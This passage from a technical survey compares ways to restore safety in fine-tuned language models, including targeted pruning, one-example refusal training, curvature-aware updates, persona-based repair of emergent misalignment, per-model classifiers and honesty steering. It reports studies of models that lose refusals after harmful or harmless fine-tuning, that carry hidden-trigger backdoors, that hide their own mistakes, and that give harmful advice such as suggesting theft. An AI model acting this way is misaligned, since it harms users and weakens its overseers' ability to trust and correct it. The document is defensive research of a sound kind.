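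The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 100 harmful ones, and also on harmless data alone. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase.

| Model and training data | Attack success before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After removing ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, summaries and harmful examples | 5.2% | 25.3% | 6.9% |
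| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, same data | 6.2% | 22.5% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, same data | 6.6% | 23.5% | 8.9% |
| Gemma-7B-it, same data | 9.3% | 70.5% | 25.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca and harmful examples | 15.5% | 80.8% | 7.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca only | – | 25.2% | 4.6% |

Summary quality hardly changed in Llama 2 and rose slightly in the other models. The last row shows a large repair where no harmful examples were involved, which is encouraging for providers whose customers upload harmless data.

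However, the scoring makes the exact rates doubtful. The list of refusal phrases includes "illegal", "As an AI" and "Hello!", so a harmful answer that contains one of them counts as safe. Ao and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). On the Llama 2 summaries, the average fell from 3.21 to 1.23, which supports the main finding. But the paper reports 0.79 for the Alpaca-only model, which is impossible on that scale.

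Removing more layers did not bring the Llama 2 summary model closer to the original. Attack success was 7.9% with five layers removed, 6.9% with ten and 8.6% with 20. These small differences may be due to chance, but they give no reason to remove more than ten layers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related weakness in Safe LoRA, an earlier method that projects whole layers onto the alignment direction. Because Safe LoRA treats each layer as a unit, it can overlook individual weights that the task needs.

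### Requirements and remaining risk

| Method | What it takes out | Models it needs | Examples it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidote | The highest-scoring weights on harmful text | Only the fine-tuned one | About 1,000 to 2,000 harmful questions and answers |
| IRR | Changes that oppose the safety vector and affect refusal | The aligned original and a harmful copy | 1,000 harmful questions with harmful answers and refusals, and at least 8 task examples |
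| NLSR | Safety-critical LoRA values that have drifted | LoRAs from two stages of alignment | Safety examples for finding the positions, besides those used in alignment |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | The LoRA from ten layers | An aligned and an unaligned version | None |

Antidote is the fallback for someone who has only the fine-tuned weights. A provider normally has the aligned original too, so it has little reason to choose a method that doesn't use it. IRR has the best evidence for keeping task performance, and it is the only one of the four methods that also applies naturally to a fully fine-tuned model. Safe Pruning LoRA is the easiest to try on a LoRA model, because it needs no data and the team can put the removed layers back.

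The published figures can't show which method leaves the least risk. Three of the papers tested Safe LoRA for comparison and got very different results. In Wu and colleagues' test on mathematics, it restored safety almost completely but cut accuracy from 43.1% to 22.6%. In Yi and colleagues' sentiment test, it kept accuracy at 94.0% but left 53.1% of answers harmful. Ao and colleagues found that it reduced attack success from 25.3% to 8.6% with a small loss of summary quality. The three tests used different models, training data, repair strengths and judges.

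Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, describe this as a general problem with repair methods, which researchers usually test on their own damaged models with their own judges. Their software library lets users run different repairs, including Antidote and NLSR, under one set of tests. Refusal of harmful requests fell in 15 of their 16 fine-tuning runs on harmless data, by between 0.3 and 64.5 percentage points. Training on code removed almost none of one model's refusals and nearly all of another's.

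How safe a model is after repair depends largely on how safe the original model was. IRR returned Llama-2-7B-Chat to its original level of safety, at which roughly one jailbreak in six still worked. Antidote and NLSR started from models with much weaker alignment, which still gave many more harmful answers after repair, even to plain requests. None of these results includes over-refusal, so the repaired models may also refuse more harmless requests.

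## Repairing a fine-tuned model with a few more training examples

A provider can also repair a fine-tuned model by training it briefly on refusals. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) did so with a single example, which pairs a request for ways to bypass system security checks with an apology and an instruction to follow security guidelines. They trained each damaged model on this pair for ten epochs, which took one to two minutes of GPU time.

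### Results on three open models

Zhang and colleagues first damaged each model by fine-tuning it on harmful examples, on an ordinary task, or on both. The table gives attack success on direct harmful requests before and after the repair.

| Training that caused the damage | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
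| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4% → 0% | 100% → 17.0% | 100% → 10.6% |
| 100 examples of total obedience | 84.5% → 0% | 81.8% → 15.5% | 90.3% → 9.7% |
| Harmful answers tied to a hidden trigger, with the trigger present | 92.7% → 0% | 82.4% → 18.2% | 92.7% → 10.6% |
| Mathematics problems only | 7.6% → 0% | 29.4% → 16.4% | 14.5% → 9.1% |
| Conversation summaries only | 30.9% → 0% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 33.9% → 10.3% |
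| Summaries and 100 harmful examples | 99.1% → 0% | 98.5% → 17.0% | 99.1% → 10.6% |

The repair hardly affected the new skills. Scores on mathematics, summaries and database queries changed by at most 0.3 points, and Llama's accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 84.9%. The repair also worked when the harmful training set included the same question about security checks, paired with a harmful answer.

Mistral and Qwen ended close to their rates from before fine-tuning, so a model that was only moderately safe then was still only moderately safe after the repair. But all three models ended slightly safer than they started, which means the repair also made them somewhat more cautious.

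Zhang and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to repair a GPT-4.1 model that had been trained on 100 harmful examples. The repair used ten examples rather than one because the service requires at least ten, and it cut attack success from 96.4% to 0%. The result is still useful evidence that the method works beyond small open models. In a separate test on Llama 2, training on the single example converged within ten epochs at 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

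### Choosing the example

The researchers selected their example from 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, with refusals written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their search looks for the example that leaves the repaired model as close as possible to two other models:

difference from the original model on harmful requests + difference from the fine-tuned model on task prompts

The difference here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to possible answers. A low total means that the model refuses as it did before fine-tuning and performs the task as it learned to during fine-tuning.

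Most teams probably don't need to search for the best example. Zhang and colleagues used the same one for all their main experiments, and several others worked about as well. On a Llama 2 model with an attack success rate of 95.2%, each of three refusals of vaguely worded requests lowered the rate to between 0% and 0.3%. Refusals of more specific requests were less reliable. An example about illegal activity lowered the rate to 0.6%, but one about malware lowered it only to 16.4% and one about personal financial advice only to 15.2%.

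The example can work without containing a proper refusal. In one case, the user asks to hear something bad and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand. Training on this exchange lowered Llama 3.1's attack success rate to 0% and Mistral's to 19.6%. The reply contains almost no information about what is harmful, so the models must have kept most of their knowledge of what is harmful through the harmful training.

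Adding more safety examples made the model only slightly safer and noticeably worse at database queries. Earlier experiments added hundreds of refusals with a much smaller drop in task performance, but they mixed the refusals with thousands of task examples. Here the training set contained only refusals, with no task examples to help preserve performance.

### Comparison with other defences

Zhang and colleagues compared their repair with seven other defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they had fine-tuned to write SQL database queries. Like their repair, two of the seven act after fine-tuning. Antidote zeroes the weights that score highest on harmful text, and DirectionAlign resets part of the weights to their aligned values. The other five prepare the model before fine-tuning or change the fine-tuning itself.

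| Method | Attack success | SQL score | General knowledge | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 14.9 | 45.81% | – |
| Fine-tuned, no defence | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.78% | – |
| Vaccine | 14.6% | 99.4 | 45.10% | 1.09 |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 94.3 | 44.58% | 0.20 |
| Antidote | 10.8% | 92.5 | 44.13% | 0.04 |
| BackdoorAlign | 6.9% | 91.5 | 43.19% | 0.21 |
| ConstrainedSFT | 3.3% | 98.5 | 45.26% | 0.25 |
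| DirectionAlign | 2.1% | 96.8 | 44.94% | 1.33 |
| STAR-DSS | 0% | 99.0 | 45.70% | 2.45 |
| One refusal | 0% | 99.4 | 45.76% | 0.02 |

The single refusal matched or beat every other defence on all four measures. STAR-DSS, which adjusts the training signal token by token, was equally safe but took almost two and a half hours longer. The test was mild, however, because SQL training had raised attack success to only 15.4%. It also left out IRR, NLSR and Safe Pruning LoRA, the weight-based repairs that use an aligned model as a reference.

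The earlier *SLDR* tests on Llama 3.1 were less favourable to one-example repair, which left more harmful answers than Antidote did. Each paper promotes its own repair method, but both report that training on one example reduces task performance less than Antidote does.

### Over-refusal, jailbreaks and relapse

The largest gap in Zhang and colleagues' evidence is that they did not test for over-refusal, which general benchmarks can miss. Over-refusal is a real risk, because training on ten refusals was enough to make Xie and colleagues' reasoning model overcautious. In Zhang and colleagues' results, safety also rose above its original level, which suggests added caution. When they scaled the correction directly in a variant of their method, anything above 1.2 times the normal size made the model refuse too many ordinary requests.

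The attack tests after repair used only direct requests and the hidden trigger. They did not include role play, optimized suffixes or prefilling, so a score of 0% does not mean that the repaired Llama resists jailbreaks.

The researchers also didn't fine-tune the repaired models again to see whether the damage returned, though it probably can. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained aligned models on 100 harmless examples and saw attack success rise from near 0% to as much as 85.7%. A provider whose customers keep training their models would have to repeat the repair and the safety test after each round of training.

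### Why one refusal might be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain their result by the shape of the safety gradient, the change in the weights that would make a refusal more likely. For one weight matrix, this gradient is itself a matrix G. Singular value decomposition splits it into simple patterns, ordered by strength:

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each number σ gives the strength of one pattern, and the share of the gradient in the k strongest patterns is

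share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all σ²)

A gradient is called low-rank when a few patterns account for most of it. For example, if a small gradient had patterns with strengths of 6, 3, 1 and 1, the two strongest would account for 45/47, or 96%, of the total squared strength. In the real models, each matrix allows thousands of patterns, but the 20 strongest accounted for 86% of the safety gradient in Llama 2, 92% in Llama 3.1, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen.

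When the researchers changed the models along these patterns alone, twenty patterns were enough to bring attack success back to its level before the harmful training. The patterns from one general refusal overlapped strongly with those from the whole set of 256, scoring 0.85 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. This suggests that different refusals push the weights in much the same direction, so one can replace the rest.

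The low rank is weaker evidence than it looks. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one matrix per token, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens in the example. A one-line answer about cooking would also have a low-rank gradient, but Zhang and colleagues don't make that comparison. The overlap between refusals is more informative, although some of it must come from their similar wording. They also write that the safety gradient is nearly opposite to the harmful one, but they don't report the angle between the two.

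They also prove that the number of training steps needn't grow with the size of the model. If the loss curves sharply in only about r directions, and the gradient shrinks only as the loss nears its minimum, the number of steps is at most proportional to

r · (ℓ/μ) · log(starting excess loss / acceptable excess loss)

Here ℓ is the largest curvature and μ measures how strongly the gradient pulls toward the minimum. This result describes how fast a model learns the example it trains on, but it doesn't explain why learning to refuse one question about security checks should make the model refuse a request for a bomb recipe.

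As an explanation, Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognize harm but disrupts the last steps that turn recognition into refusal. They measured how sensitive the model's answers were to small changes in its weights, using 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 science questions with correct answers. In the starting model, the single most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science answers. Fine-tuning an aligned model on 100 harmless examples then made refusals 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in the last layer's final feed-forward matrix. In a parallel test, science answers became only 1.2 times as sensitive.

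The researchers also translated the model's internal activity into likely next words, layer by layer. After fine-tuning, refusal words still gained strength in the middle and late layers, but compliance words gained more. A small correction could make refusal the stronger response again for all harmful requests at once. This fits the finding that even an evasive reply repaired Llama, and it suggests that the method depends on earlier alignment training, since a model that never learned to refuse has no refusal tendency to restore.

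### Curvature-aware restoration

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, make a different kind of small update. They raise the loss on harmful text directly, in the directions that matter least to the task:

change = H⁻¹ · ∇L(harmful text)

The matrix H describes how sharply the loss on task examples curves in each direction. Suppose the harmful gradient is (1, 1), and the task loss has a curvature of 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The change is then (0.01, 1), so the update barely moves the weights in the direction that would hurt the task most. The exact matrix is far too large to compute, so the researchers approximate it from a few trial steps and update only the LoRA weights. Their algorithm listing has a minus sign that would make harmful text more likely, but the formula above has the correct sign.

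Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Dolly, a general set of instructions and answers, and then applied the repair. The share of harmful answers fell from 25.5% to 3.0% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 24.7% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 21.4% to 0% in Llama 2 7B. The repair used about 300 harmful examples and several hundred task examples, and its three rounds took just over 20 minutes on one large GPU.

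The models' math scores also returned to roughly their original levels, rising from 60.2% to 75.1% in Qwen. This may be partly because each round also shrinks the LoRA weights slightly, which weakens whatever fine-tuning had added. The loss on Dolly rose a little in all three models, as one would expect if the repair undid some of the fine-tuning.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Bach and colleagues tested their repair against prefilling. When they supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer, attacks on the repaired Llama 3.1 succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% without the repair and 47.4% for the original model. The repair restored most refusals of direct requests but only about half of the lost resistance to prefilling. A one-example repair could easily have the same weakness.

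### Reversing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after training on code with hidden security flaws, praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, differs from a loss of refusal, and testing whether a model refuses harmful requests may miss it.

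In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that briefly training a misaligned model on good examples reverses the misalignment. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers to 44 test prompts were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous answer. The paper describes this as 120 examples, although 35 steps of four make 140. Training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

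The researchers suggest that bad examples strengthen a character the model learned in pretraining. They found a pattern of internal activity that normally appears when the model processes speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the models fine-tuned on bad examples behave better. If fine-tuning mainly strengthens such a character, a little good data may be enough to weaken it again.

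The model repaired with secure code was less likely to write insecure code afterward than the one repaired with health advice, so the health examples had suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully removing the insecure coding that caused it. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours remained above their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to this type of misalignment and do not expect light fine-tuning to fix every kind.

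### Repairs from other subjects and tasks

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether the good examples have to resemble the bad ones. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make 12 datasets, each with a harmful and a safe answer to every prompt. Using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, they misaligned a model on each dataset and then repaired it with the safe answers from each of the 12.

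Most repairs brought misalignment close to zero on 240 prompts from 29 subjects, whichever dataset had caused it. The repairs generalized more broadly than the misalignment, which had spread easily from one subject to another but less easily from one task to another. A team that finds a misaligned model therefore doesn't need to identify the exact source before starting a repair.

These repairs were much larger than OpenAI's. Each used 4,100 examples, as many as the harmful training, and took 20 to 75 minutes on one GPU. The results show that repairs carry over between subjects and tasks, but not how few examples would be enough.

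Askin and colleagues also repaired models using an aligned teacher model. In one version, the damaged model wrote its own answers to the 240 broad prompts and was trained on the teacher's probabilities for each token. This brought misalignment close to the original model's level. A team that still has its aligned original could use it as the teacher, without writing any safe answers.

### Answer length and the 40-example repair

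Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first found an even faster repair. They trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Each stage drew on 6,000 questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. The researchers tracked misalignment by sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

Training on risky advice misaligned the model in the first stage, and training on just 40 safe examples then sharply reduced the misalignment. The model stayed aligned even when the researchers resumed training it on risky advice, so the safe examples seemed to have made it immune to that training.

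The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so the researchers rewrote the answers to similar lengths and repeated the experiment. This time, the model could become misaligned again after the repair, and the near-instant recovery largely disappeared.

The control overturns two conclusions by showing that the content of the forty examples of good advice did not repair the model by itself, and that the repair did not protect the model from later harmful training. Rao and colleagues don't explain how length produced the effect. Longer answers give the model more text to learn from at each step, and they may also have taught it a careful style that the automated judge rated as aligned.

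Risky advice still misaligned the model, and safe advice of matched length still realigned it. It is unclear how quickly, because the abstract says that rapid realignment largely disappeared, while a figure caption describes realignment soon after the lengths were matched. Rao and colleagues say their results do not mean that emergent misalignment is absent.

The control gives a reason to doubt any exact count of the examples a repair needs until someone repeats the repair with good and bad answers of equal length. It doesn't refute OpenAI's result, since that experiment used a different model and mostly different kinds of data.

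### Misalignment that returns with a cue

A repair can also leave misalignment that the usual tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired models could pass the standard questions about unrelated subjects. But even after 10,000 examples, misaligned answers came back when the researchers added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembled the original code training.

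In a related experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code and good conversations in one training set. When 90% of the set was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions but 25.0% of the time with the coding instruction. For GPT-4.1, the figures were at most 2.1% and 43.3%.

OpenAI's repair with secure code might leave less of this hidden misalignment than general conversation does, because it corrects the model in the setting where it learned the bad behavior. The lower rate of insecure code after that repair supports this, but Wang and colleagues did not test it with such cues. Until someone does, good examples in the same format as the bad ones are the more cautious choice, perhaps with some general conversation.

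Dubiński and colleagues still consider such repairs worthwhile because they often remove the misalignment that appears without a cue and make it less frequent when a cue is present.

### Stopping before the damage appears

A team that controls the fine-tuning may be able to avoid the repair. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B became consistently more misaligned than copies trained on secure code. Askin and colleagues also misaligned models of 7 to 14 billion weights with harmful advice and tutoring, but the largest models may be more vulnerable to subtle data such as flawed code.

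The models learned most of the task before they became misaligned. Across the seven training runs that led to misalignment, the last aligned checkpoint had already reached 93% of final task performance on average. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 93.3% by step 8 of 40 and was still aligned. The lowest figure was 75.1%, in a Qwen3-235B run.

GPT-4o's fine-tuning service gave no access to such checkpoints, so the researchers lowered the learning rate to 3% of its usual value instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Early stopping and a lower learning rate are both easy to add to a fine-tuning run, but a team can choose the right checkpoint only if it tests for misalignment during training. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that early stopping protected some models better than others. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved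 much like the fully trained version, whereas the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than the copy trained on secure code.

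## Combining pruning and small-scale fine-tuning with other safeguards

Researchers have tested only a few combinations of these methods. They have pruned models before training them further, and they have added safety examples to training while also changing the prompt. Most other combinations, such as pruning plus a safety classifier, are plausible but untested.

### Pruning before training on bad advice

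Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning can prevent emergent misalignment. They used three sets of 6,000 examples each: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. For each set, they took four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on 5,000 examples.
2. Have this misaligned copy answer the prompts from the other 1,000.
3. Score the weights on those answers with the signed score, and prune the selected weights from the original model.
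4. Fine-tune the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples and compare it with the copy.

Each model answered eight open-ended questions in two formats. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if GPT-4o rated it coherent but badly misaligned, and only if it was unrelated to the subject of the training data. Without the last condition, a model trained on risky investment advice would count as broadly misaligned for giving such advice to a user who wants quick money.

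Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in Llama 8B and in the Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights. When a user complained about her husband, the 14-billion-weight Qwen model trained on bad medical advice suggested stealing from him to gain leverage, while the pruned version suggested couples therapy.

In most cases, pruning the weights found with one kind of advice also reduced misalignment after training on another. This transfer is stronger evidence than the results for the same kind of advice, because the researchers chose their pruning settings to minimize misalignment in the same-advice case. It also makes the method more practical, since a provider rarely knows in advance what bad data a customer will upload.

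Pruning limits how far the trained behaviour spreads, but a pruned model trained on bad medical advice will still give bad medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 10 of how strongly answers showed the trained behaviour, the original models scored at most 0.54. Fine-tuning raised scores to almost the same high level with and without pruning. Providers therefore still need to check the training data.

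Removing random weights of similar size had no effect. Removing the weights behind answers to harmful requests, as in the main experiments, reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally and by much less. A team worried about both problems would need to prune for each, but Orgad and colleagues did not test the two prunings together. In one case, pruning against emergent misalignment made the 14-billion-weight Qwen model significantly worse at programming, when the weights to remove were identified from the sports data.

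The experiment did not include insecure code, the training data that first revealed emergent misalignment. Different training might also misalign the model without using the pruned weights. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a rank-1 LoRA on a single matrix was enough to misalign a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, with misalignment rates of 9.5% to 21.5%.

Orgad and colleagues' main experiments showed that pruning before further training also helps when the training data is harmless, but gives little protection against deliberate training on harmful examples.

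### Diluting the bad advice with conversation

A provider can also dilute the bad examples with ordinary conversations, which requires no pruning. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on the same three kinds of advice, with ordinary conversations making up half of each training set. Only one, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights trained on financial advice, became significantly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%.

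The good conversations may not fully explain the low rates of misalignment. Three of the six models were versions of Gemma, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a Gemma model was harder to misalign even without such conversations. It needed three epochs of full fine-tuning to reach 10% misalignment, whereas a Qwen model reached up to 36% after one. Dubiński and colleagues also found that misalignment hidden by good conversations can return when a prompt resembles the bad examples. Pruned models also need to be tested with such prompts, because Orgad and colleagues' eight questions included none.

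### Pruning before or after instruction tuning

A team compressing a model has to decide whether to prune it before or after training it to follow instructions. Xu and colleagues tried both orders on LLaMA-2 7B, removing half of the weights. They trained on the full set of instructions used for the Tülu-2 models, so their fine-tuning was not small-scale.

| Test | Unpruned | SparseGPT, then training | Training, then SparseGPT | Wanda, then training | Training, then Wanda |
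|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (1 to 10) | 5.93 | 5.18 | 4.12 | 5.25 | 3.86 |
| General knowledge | 48.8 | 41.5 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 36.7 |
| Summarising | 7.5 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Truthfulness | 57.7 | 36.5 | 57.5 | 35.9 | 41.9 |

Pruning before training preserved more ability in conversation, general knowledge and summarising, because the training adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the removed ones. Training first gave better truthfulness scores here, but not with some other pruning patterns, so the truthfulness results don't support a clear rule.

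The safety results were also mixed. Models pruned before instruction tuning wrote less toxic text overall than models pruned afterward, but chose stereotyped answers more often. Xu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning causes both changes and that pruning afterward would weaken them. They did not measure whether the models refused harmful requests, but Dhoka and colleagues' experiments with removing layers suggest that refusal would depend heavily on whether the later training included safety examples.

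Training after pruning can also undo the compression. If M is the pruning mask and a LoRA adds the change BA, merging the LoRA gives

W′ = M ⊙ W + BA

The LoRA update BA is nonzero almost everywhere, so merging it into the pruned weights W fills in most of the zeros. Applying the pruning mask M again gives M ⊙ (W + BA), which restores the zeros but also deletes part of what the LoRA learned. To avoid this, a team can apply the mask throughout training, so that the model learns to work without the missing weights. Refilling the zeros matters less in targeted pruning, where the aim is to remove the old values rather than save memory, but the team still has to test for harmful answers again after the merge.

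Quantization avoids much of this difficulty. Storing the trained model at 8 bits per weight halved its size, as pruning did, but left its conversation score at 5.81 and its truthfulness at 57.8.

### Safety examples and a changed prompt

Many developers place a safety prompt before the user's request, telling the model, for example, to be helpful while remaining safe. Meta recommended one for Llama 2-Chat and used it in all the tests in its technical report. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that models stayed much safer when developers fine-tuned them without the safety prompt and added it only at deployment than when they used the same prompt at both stages.

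They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K mathematics problems for six epochs, and also trained some versions once on 2,483 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues. They then measured attack success on two new sets of requests. DirectHarm4 contains 400 plainly worded harmful requests, and GSM-Danger contains 100 requests that begin like a mathematics problem and end by asking for something harmful.

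| Safety prompt | Safety examples | DirectHarm4 | GSM-Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 11.00% | 22% |
| Never | Yes | 0.25% | 14% |
| In training and deployment | No | 15.75% | 38% |
| In training and deployment | Yes | 2.50% | 12% |
| In deployment only | No | 1.83% | 5% |
| In deployment only | Yes | 0.75% | 4% |

Safety examples alone nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, which resemble the examples. They worked less well on the disguised requests, where adding the prompt at deployment lowered attack success from 14% to 4%. The safety examples helped little when the model already had the prompt at deployment, and on GSM-Danger the difference was one answer.

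The results with safety examples come from single runs, and the GSM-Danger requests are all similar, each asking for a social media post that encourages dangerous behaviour. The results therefore show that safety examples can fail to protect against an unfamiliar form of request, but they do not show how well the changed prompt handles disguised requests in general.

Without safety examples, using the prompt throughout was worse than never using it, probably because the model learns from the mathematics data to answer every request that follows the prompt, so the prompt no longer makes it cautious. This explanation would fit Dubiński and colleagues' finding that bad behaviour can stay tied to the format of its training data. Lyu and colleagues write that they do not yet understand the mechanism well.

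Adding the prompt only at deployment lowered the model's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 33.4% without any prompt to 30.0%, still above the 20.3% it scored before fine-tuning. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same change lowered attack success on DirectHarm4 from 22.75% to 4.50%, and accuracy stayed near 72%.

The prompt only partly protected the fine-tuned Llama against stronger attacks. Optimized suffixes succeeded 36.7% of the time without the prompt and 15.0% with it, compared with 2.0% against the original model with the prompt. Lyu and colleagues write that their method is compatible with other defences, including the projection method Safe LoRA, but they did not test those combinations.

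### Adding a classifier for each fine-tuned model

A safety classifier is a separate program that blocks harmful requests or answers without changing the main model's weights. General classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard 4 work with any model, whereas *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) builds a small classifier for each fine-tuned version of a model. This classifier uses the model's internal activity as it processes a request to estimate how likely the request is to be harmful. If the estimate is high, the system refuses. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

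Setting up the classifier for a new model takes 50 prompts from the model's task. A program averages the model's activity in each layer over these prompts and passes the averages to a second network, which produces the classifier's weights in one step. Building the second network takes much more work. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on each of 18 datasets, then used harmful requests from BeaverTails to train a classifier for each version. A provider could reuse the second network across many customers' models, but a team with a single model would gain little from building one.

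Aliev and colleagues tested the system on 12 versions of each base model, all fine-tuned on datasets that were not used to train the second network. They compared it with Zhang and colleagues' one-refusal repair.

| Model and safeguard | Task accuracy | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 69.3% | 22.4% | 23.3% | 22.2% |
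| With one-refusal repair | 54.0% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| With HyperSafe | 68.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2 7B, fine-tuned | 73.0% | 19.2% | 18.6% | 30.8% |
| With one-refusal repair | 66.6% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6.6% |
| With HyperSafe | 72.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Zhang and colleagues found that one-refusal repair changed task scores by at most 0.3 points, but Aliev and colleagues found much larger losses. In their worst case, Llama's accuracy on science questions fell from 86.6% to 18.8%. The two groups used different tasks and perhaps different training settings, and Aliev and colleagues were promoting a competing method. Still, a drop this large is a good reason to repeat the task's test after every repair.

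HyperSafe reduced Llama's performance on two tasks by more than the average. Accuracy at sorting news articles fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, and the score on general instructions fell from 37.8% to 34.4%. Allowed requests go to the unchanged model, so these losses probably come from the classifier blocking harmless requests.

The comparison with Llama Guard 4 is not entirely fair to Llama Guard 4. Aliev and colleagues report a harmful rate of 53.6% for Llama Guard 4 on BeaverTails and 0.1% for HyperSafe. Without a safeguard, the fine-tuned Llama models gave harmful answers to at most 41.7% of those requests, so the 53.6% must be the share of requests that Llama Guard 4 failed to flag, many of which the model would have answered safely anyway. HyperSafe was also trained on other requests from BeaverTails. On AdvBench and HEx-PHI, which neither system was trained on according to the paper, Llama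 Guard 4 missed 6.5% and 6.7% of requests.

All three test sets contain direct requests, so HyperSafe's near-zero rates do not show that it resists jailbreaks. HyperSafe also judges only the request, so it would let through an innocent question even when a misaligned model gives a harmful answer. A classifier that reads answers could catch some of these harmful answers.

HyperSafe increases the number of weights by 3% to 4% and does not slow down allowed answers. Llama Guard 4 requires running a second model with 12 billion weights. HyperSafe has not been tested on pruned models, and pruning could alter the activity that its classifier relies on.

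### Steering the model while it writes

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it generates text, without changing its weights. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used it mainly to make models more honest. They tested Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Qwen3.6 with 27 billion, which are larger than most models in pruning studies.

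The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a program. For each scenario, the model wrote one answer that admitted the mistake and one that hid it. The researchers then used a simple classifier to find the direction v that best separated the model's internal activity for the two kinds of answer.

For each token, the steering program measures how far the activity h lies along this direction, ρ = h · v. If ρ is below a boundary m, the program moves it to a target s:

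h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

If the boundary is 2 and the target is 5, the program moves a token from 1 to 5 and leaves a token at 3 unchanged. A variant instead reflects the token across the boundary, from 1 to 3, so a token just below the boundary changes only slightly.

The method also worked on a model with emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice had lowered its score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised the score to 79.4% with the fixed target and 74.6% with reflection. The steering direction came from the model before this fine-tuning, so a provider might be able to find it once and reuse it in many fine-tuned versions.

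These scores are well above the original 56.3%, so steering made the model more honest than it was before the damage. They are not evidence that steering removed other misaligned behaviour, and Herbster and colleagues leave steering toward refusal for future work.

Steering takes little extra compute because it adds only a short calculation per token. The larger drawback can be a loss of ability. Adding the same amount to every token lowered scores on all three general benchmarks and made long conversations repetitive. Reflection preserved ability best. The fixed target reduced Llama's general ability during honesty steering because much ordinary text fell near or below the boundary and triggered a correction.

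### Which failures each safeguard covers

| Safeguard | What it helps with | Main gap | Cost for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted pruning | Harmful answers, including some after refusal fails | Later training on harmful examples | None |
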